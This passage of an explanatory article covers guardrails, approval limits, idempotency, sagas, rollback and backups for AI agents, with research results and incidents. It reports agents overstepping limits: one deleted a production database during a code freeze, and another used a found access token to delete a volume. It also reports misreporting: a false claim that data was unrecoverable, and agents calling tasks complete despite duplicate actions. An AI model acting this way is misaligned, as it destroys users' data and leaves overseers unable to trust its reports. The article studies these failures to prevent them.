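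| Refund over $200 | As above, with approval from a named member of staff | Payment system requires an approval for that booking and amount | Flight change and refund both wait; the airline holds the seats for four hours | Refund staff, then a supervisor after two hours |
| Cancel a ticket | Never | The credential doesn't permit it | The call fails; the agent offers a transfer | Customer-service staff |
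| Confirm a change or refund | Only what the airline's records show | Harness fills in a fixed text from those records | The customer learns that the request hasn't gone through | Customer-service staff |
| Connect to any other system | Never | Network rules | The connection fails | Security staff |
| Write to its instructions, limits or log | Never | File permissions and a separate account for the log | The write fails | Engineer on call |
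| Keep working | 25 model calls, 10 minutes, $2 of model use | Counters and a clock in the harness | The run stops; the customer learns that staff will take over | Customer-service staff |
| Try again after refusals | Three refusals in a row | Harness counts them | The run stops; staff receive the case with its trace | Customer-service staff |
| Write while a check is out of order | Never | Harness treats a crash or timeout as a refusal | The customer learns of the delay | Engineer on call |

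For every refusal, the harness logs the call, the limit that applied and the version of the table.

Under this specification, the original run would go differently from line 5 onward. At 14:02:16, the agent asks to change the flight and refund $686. The harness subtracts $726 from $1,412 and finds that the amount is right but above $200. It sends the refund staff one request with both flights, both fares, the amount and the card. The customer reads that a staff member has to approve the refund and that the airline is holding the seats until 18:02.

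If the staff approve, the harness makes the change, reads the booking and the payment back, and sends the confirmation. If nobody responds, a supervisor is notified at 16:02. The flight change and the refund are held for approval together because the customer might not want the cheaper flight without the refund.

The agent could still add its own sentence that sounds like a confirmation, so the harness should include its fixed text whenever a write has failed or is pending. The customer then at least sees the true status.

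The airline will need to adjust the $200 limit once it has some experience with it. If staff approve 299 of 300 requests in a month, the limit may be lower than necessary, or staff may have stopped reading the requests. To find out which, the airline could do as Anthropic did and occasionally add a test request with an obviously wrong amount that the payment system will never pay. If staff catch these, the airline has some reason to trust the approvals and can consider raising the limit. If staff miss them, a higher limit would at least leave fewer requests to read, but the harness's own checks would then have to catch the wrong refunds.

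## How does a system recover after an agent has gone wrong?

An agent that stays within its limits can still leave a job half finished, because a run may stop between two permitted steps. Recovery means either finishing the job or repairing what the agent did. The methods below are ordered from lightest to heaviest, and each depends on preparations made before the failure.

| Method | What it does | What must exist beforehand |
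|---|---|---|
| Retry | Sends the failed call again | A way to recognise a repeat, or to check whether the first attempt worked |
| Resume from a checkpoint | Continues the run from its last saved point | A saved copy of the agent's context and a log of finished calls |
| Roll back | Returns files or a database to an earlier state | A snapshot or backup that the agent can't damage, and a tested way to restore it |
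| Compensate | Offsets finished actions with new ones | A compensating action for each step, and the details it needs, such as a booking number |
| Hand over to a person | Lets someone decide what to do about the rest | The trace, a list of what is still open, and a person with the access to fix it |

After serious damage, somebody should stop the agent and cancel its credentials before trying any of these recovery methods, or the agent may keep changing the systems during the repair. It also helps to know the cause first. Knight Capital's staff, for example, made the firm's losses worse by removing the code that worked.

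### A refund that stops halfway

Suppose the airline now lets its agent cancel refundable tickets, and a customer wants to cancel booking M4T8, which cost $686. The agent has to cancel the booking, refund the money and send a confirmation by e-mail.

1. 10:14:02: the harness saves the three planned steps in a log.
2. 10:14:03: the booking system cancels M4T8, and the harness logs the result.
3. 10:14:05: the harness logs that it is about to request the refund, then sends the request.
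4. 10:14:06: the payment provider refunds $686.
5. 10:14:06: the harness crashes before it can log the provider's answer.
6. 10:15:30: the harness restarts and reads the log, which shows a finished cancellation and a refund without a result.

The log would look the same if the request had never reached the provider. If the harness retries without checking, the provider pays another $686 and the customer receives $1,372. If the harness treats the refund as complete, the customer might receive nothing.

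An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a booking's status to "cancelled" is idempotent, so the harness could safely repeat that step. Paying a $686 refund isn't, but an idempotency key can make it so. The key is a code for one particular refund, such as `refund-M4T8-1`, which the harness creates and saves in the log before the first request. After the restart, the harness sends the same request with the same key. The provider finds the key in its records, pays nothing more and returns the original result, so the harness can go on to the e-mail.

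The key has to stay the same across attempts. If the harness generates a new key for each attempt, the provider treats the attempts as separate refunds. A key can also be too general. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) computes keys from the task, the tool's name and the arguments, which assumes that two identical calls within a task are the same action. If the airline owed two passengers $343 each on the same card, the provider could mistake the second refund for a repeat and pay only one. Adding the passenger's ticket number to the key would prevent this.

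### How often do retries duplicate an action?

Sah and colleagues ran agents on 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault, to distinguish agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. In the main test, the server made the requested change but its response never reached the agent.

Two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks when there were no faults. On those tasks, they succeeded in only 47% of the runs with faults. When the harness simply repeated failed calls, 53% of trials ended with a duplicate action. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 did no better, completing 79% of tasks without faults but recovering in only 21% of cases when the harness blindly repeated failed calls.

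Attaching a key to every call raised recovery from 21% to just 33%, because only three of the 12 services recognised keys. When the researchers made all 12 recognise them, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Twelve workflows are too few for precise rates, but the results suggest that the services were a bigger obstacle than the models.

The moment of the fault matters too. On four of the workflows, Sah and colleagues compared recovery rates for faults before, during and after the change:

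| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After it, with the answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Keys made so little difference here because none of these four services recognised them. Retrying is safe if the action hasn't changed anything yet, and checking helps if it has finished, but a half-finished change is harder to recover from. In one workflow, an interrupted Git command left a lock file behind, and later attempts failed because nothing removed it.

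### Why checking first can fail

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) graded 25,930 runs by nine recent models on six simulated services. The instructions normally asked the agent to perform every action exactly once. When only the server's answer was lost, the strongest models checked whether the action had gone through before retrying, and duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the original request was still on its way, the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

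These results are consistent with the poor ones for Gemini and GLM, because in those cases the harness repeated the call without checking first. In Li's tests, too, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when the harness retried automatically.

Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem of late requests. Applied to the refund, the argument goes like this:

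1. A refund request times out. It may be lost, or it may be late and take effect after a delay δ.
2. Until the refund takes effect, every check returns "no refund" in both cases.
3. If the request is lost, the only way to finish the job is to send it again. Suppose the harness always finishes within a time T.
4. If the request is merely late, the harness has received the same information, so it sends the request again.
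5. The original request then takes effect as well, and the customer receives two refunds.

This happens whenever δ > T + λ, where λ is the time a completed refund takes to appear in the records. If the provider guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the harness can wait for Δ + λ and then check safely. Few services publish such a limit. When Li drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting even an hour per run worked less well than using keys.

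When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. A harness that attaches the keys itself avoids both mistakes.

Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so the airline would need its nightly comparison with the bank's records to find a double refund.

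### Sagas and compensating actions

A key prevents a second refund, but it doesn't help if the provider refuses the first one after the booking has been cancelled. Databases handle this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect either completely or not at all. A long transaction can hold up everyone else who needs the same data, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. If a step fails, compensating transactions make up for the steps that succeeded. Usually each step has its own compensating transaction, and the system runs these in reverse order.

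For the cancelled ticket, the pairs would be:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the booking | Book the same flight again | The seat may be gone, or the fare may be higher |
| Refund $686 | Charge the card $686 | The bank may decline the charge |
| Send the e-mail | None, only a correction | The customer has read the first message |

The harness sends the e-mail last because nobody can unsend it. By then, the harness has confirmed the cancellation and the refund, so no later step can make the message false. If the e-mail fails to send, the harness can try again, and a duplicate would do little harm.

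Undoing earlier steps isn't always the right choice. If the provider permanently refuses the refund, booking the flight again would be pointless, because the customer doesn't want it. Staff should find another way to refund the customer. But if the agent has cancelled the wrong booking, the airline should restore it quickly, before somebody else buys the seat.

A crash can also interrupt a compensating action, so Restate, which makes software for such workflows, tells developers to make these actions idempotent, meaning that repeating one has the same effect as running it once. Its documentation also describes services that let a program reserve something and confirm it later. An unconfirmed reservation usually expires by itself, which leaves less to undo.

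*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) makes the harness hold back irreversible actions. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then writes a confirmation e-mail. The harness makes the reservations immediately but keeps the e-mail in a queue. If a booking fails, the harness cancels the others and discards the e-mail.

Atomix cleanly finished 17 of 30 τ-bench retail tasks (57%) in a test using GPT-4.1 with a 30% chance of a fault on each call. Most of the alternatives finished between 0% and 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the run finished 16, so Atomix had no real advantage over that method here. It did better on actions that a checkpoint can't undo. In a separate test, it held back all 500 e-mails that shouldn't go out and released all 500 that should. It can do this only if a developer has correctly marked e-mail as irreversible.

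### Can the agent work out how to undo its actions?

A developer can't easily write a saga in advance for an agent that chooses its own steps. *SagaLLM* (2025) has language models plan the task together with its compensating actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead has the harness log what the agent does. After a failure, the harness retries the call, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally goes back through the log and compensates for the completed calls. It gets pairs of actions and compensations, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", from the developer's settings or the tools' descriptions. If neither has them, it queries a language model.

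On τ²-bench's airline tasks, RAC raised the success rate from 82% to 97%, the same rate as SagaLLM. A run could count as successful if the agent declined the task and left no damage. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking was set up to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. A plain agent failed all three attempts, while RAC succeeded in two. When Perera and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the more capable GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three.

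Three attempts per task are too few to show much about either model, but a bad plan can clearly cause further problems. When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits on another task, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. They had repaired its code to get it to run, so the original might behave differently.

RAC also has a risky default. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is correct for a tool that searches for flights but wrong for one that sends e-mail. It would be safer to treat any tool without a known compensating action as irreversible and ask a person before using it.

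### Rolling back files and context

Rollback is simplest when all the changes are on one computer. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials, using scripted runs that changed files and made no model calls. After the files are restored, the agent's context also needs correcting, because it still describes the changes as if they were in place.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps a record of the failed attempt, so the agent may avoid repeating it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for requesting a rollback. The agent has to state a concrete reason, and it returns to an earlier point with a lesson about what went wrong. This can help with mistakes the agent recognises, but an agent that wrongly reports success has no reason to request a rollback.

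A separate program can make the decision instead. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, whose undo agent records executed actions and can reverse each group of them, depending on a score of the problem's severity. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) sets a stricter condition, making a run's effects final only if they meet the task's requirements and break no invariants.

None of these methods can restore systems that someone else runs. Sah and colleagues left checkpoints out of their comparison partly because an agent's operator can't take a snapshot of a payment or cloud service. According to Li, AgentRewind treats calls to outside systems as irreversible and replays their results from its log.

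### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that also hosts its customers' apps. The agent deleted his production database, which held the live data, during a code freeze in which he had told it to change nothing.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, he wrote on 19 July that Replit had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried it anyway and found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data "manually", but in both accounts he got it back and the agent had been wrong.

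Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Lemkin thought the agent might have invented its answer or lacked information about the option. Either is possible, but the public reports don't establish which happened.

An agent's claim about what is recoverable needs the same checking as its claim to have finished a task. If Lemkin had believed the agent when it said his data couldn't be recovered, he might have started rebuilding data he still had. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent.

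### PocketOS, April 2026

A similar deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. The company used Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is known comes from PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, and its cloud provider, Railway, and both have an interest in how people see the case.

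Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. While working on something unrelated, the agent found a Railway access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. The agent used it to delete the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

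The same call also cut off PocketOS's access to its backups. Crane said they were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Abdelwahab, however, writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website. PocketOS started rebuilding its data by hand, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

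Railway eventually recovered the data from separate disaster-recovery copies at another site, which the agent hadn't deleted. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Railway has since applied its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

Other Railway customers received less encouraging answers. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help after deleting a volume through the API on 13 April. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect the data inside them from database commands. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after deleting part of a database with such a command, and the first answer was that Railway could do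 nothing without existing backups.

### Backups beyond the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The airline should keep its backups in a separate account and never store that account's login details on a machine where the agent runs. It should also set a minimum age before anyone can delete a backup, so that an administrator's stolen password isn't enough to remove them all. More frequent backups reduce how much data is lost. If the airline backs up its database only at midnight and the agent deletes it at 17:00, the airline loses 17 hours of bookings when it restores the database.

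Having a backup doesn't guarantee that it will restore. According to the forum thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, another Railway customer had intact backups, but each attempt to restore them produced a disk that never connected to the database, and the system then removed it. Wu's backups themselves failed for 60 days before they worked again. A monthly trial restore would have exposed either fault before anyone needed the data.

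For the airline, a rehearsal could look like this:

1. Restore the latest backup to a separate computer, without using the main account.
2. Compare the number of bookings and the date of the newest one with the live system.
3. Record how long the restore took and who had to be available.
4. On a test copy of the payment system, stop the harness just after a refund and before it logs the result. Restart it and check that the customer received one refund and one e-mail.
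5. Give an unfinished case to a member of staff and see whether they can complete it from the trace and the list of open steps.

The last step is to test the handover, which can also fail. For booking M4T8, the person would need to know that the cancellation succeeded, that the refund has no recorded result, which key the harness used, and that the customer hasn't received an e-mail. If they saw only the message "refund failed", they might well pay the $686 again.

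### What nobody can undo

*NaSh* (2025) notes that a service may allow an undo only within a time limit, may undo an action without refunding the payment, or may offer no undo at all. It proposes that every call return its undo conditions along with its result. A harness could then work out how long a whole task stays reversible. If an agent books a hotel that the customer can cancel until 18:00 today and a flight they can cancel until tomorrow, the whole trip is reversible only until 18:00 today.

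Other people can also act on a change before anyone reverses it. Once the airline cancels a booking, another customer may buy the seat, and restoring the first booking would then take the seat from that customer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

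The longer a mistake goes undetected, the less useful rollback becomes. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) deals with transactions that the system treated as correct but people later found to be wrong. Suppose the airline discovers that its agent paid an unjustified refund a week ago. Restoring last week's database would erase a week of other customers' bookings, and the bank would still have paid the money. The airline has to correct that refund without changing anything else.

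None of these methods can undo the disclosure of information. If the agent e-mails a passenger's passport details to a stranger, the airline can ask the stranger to delete the message, but it can't make sure that no copy remains. Beyond that, it can only warn the passenger and help limit the consequences.

A false report can do lasting damage in the same way. The customer in the original airline run may have read that the new flight was confirmed and booked a non-refundable hotel for 18 May. Correcting the flight booking later wouldn't recover the money spent on the hotel. The airline would have to search its traces for everyone who received a false confirmation, tell them, and decide whether to reimburse what they spent because of it.
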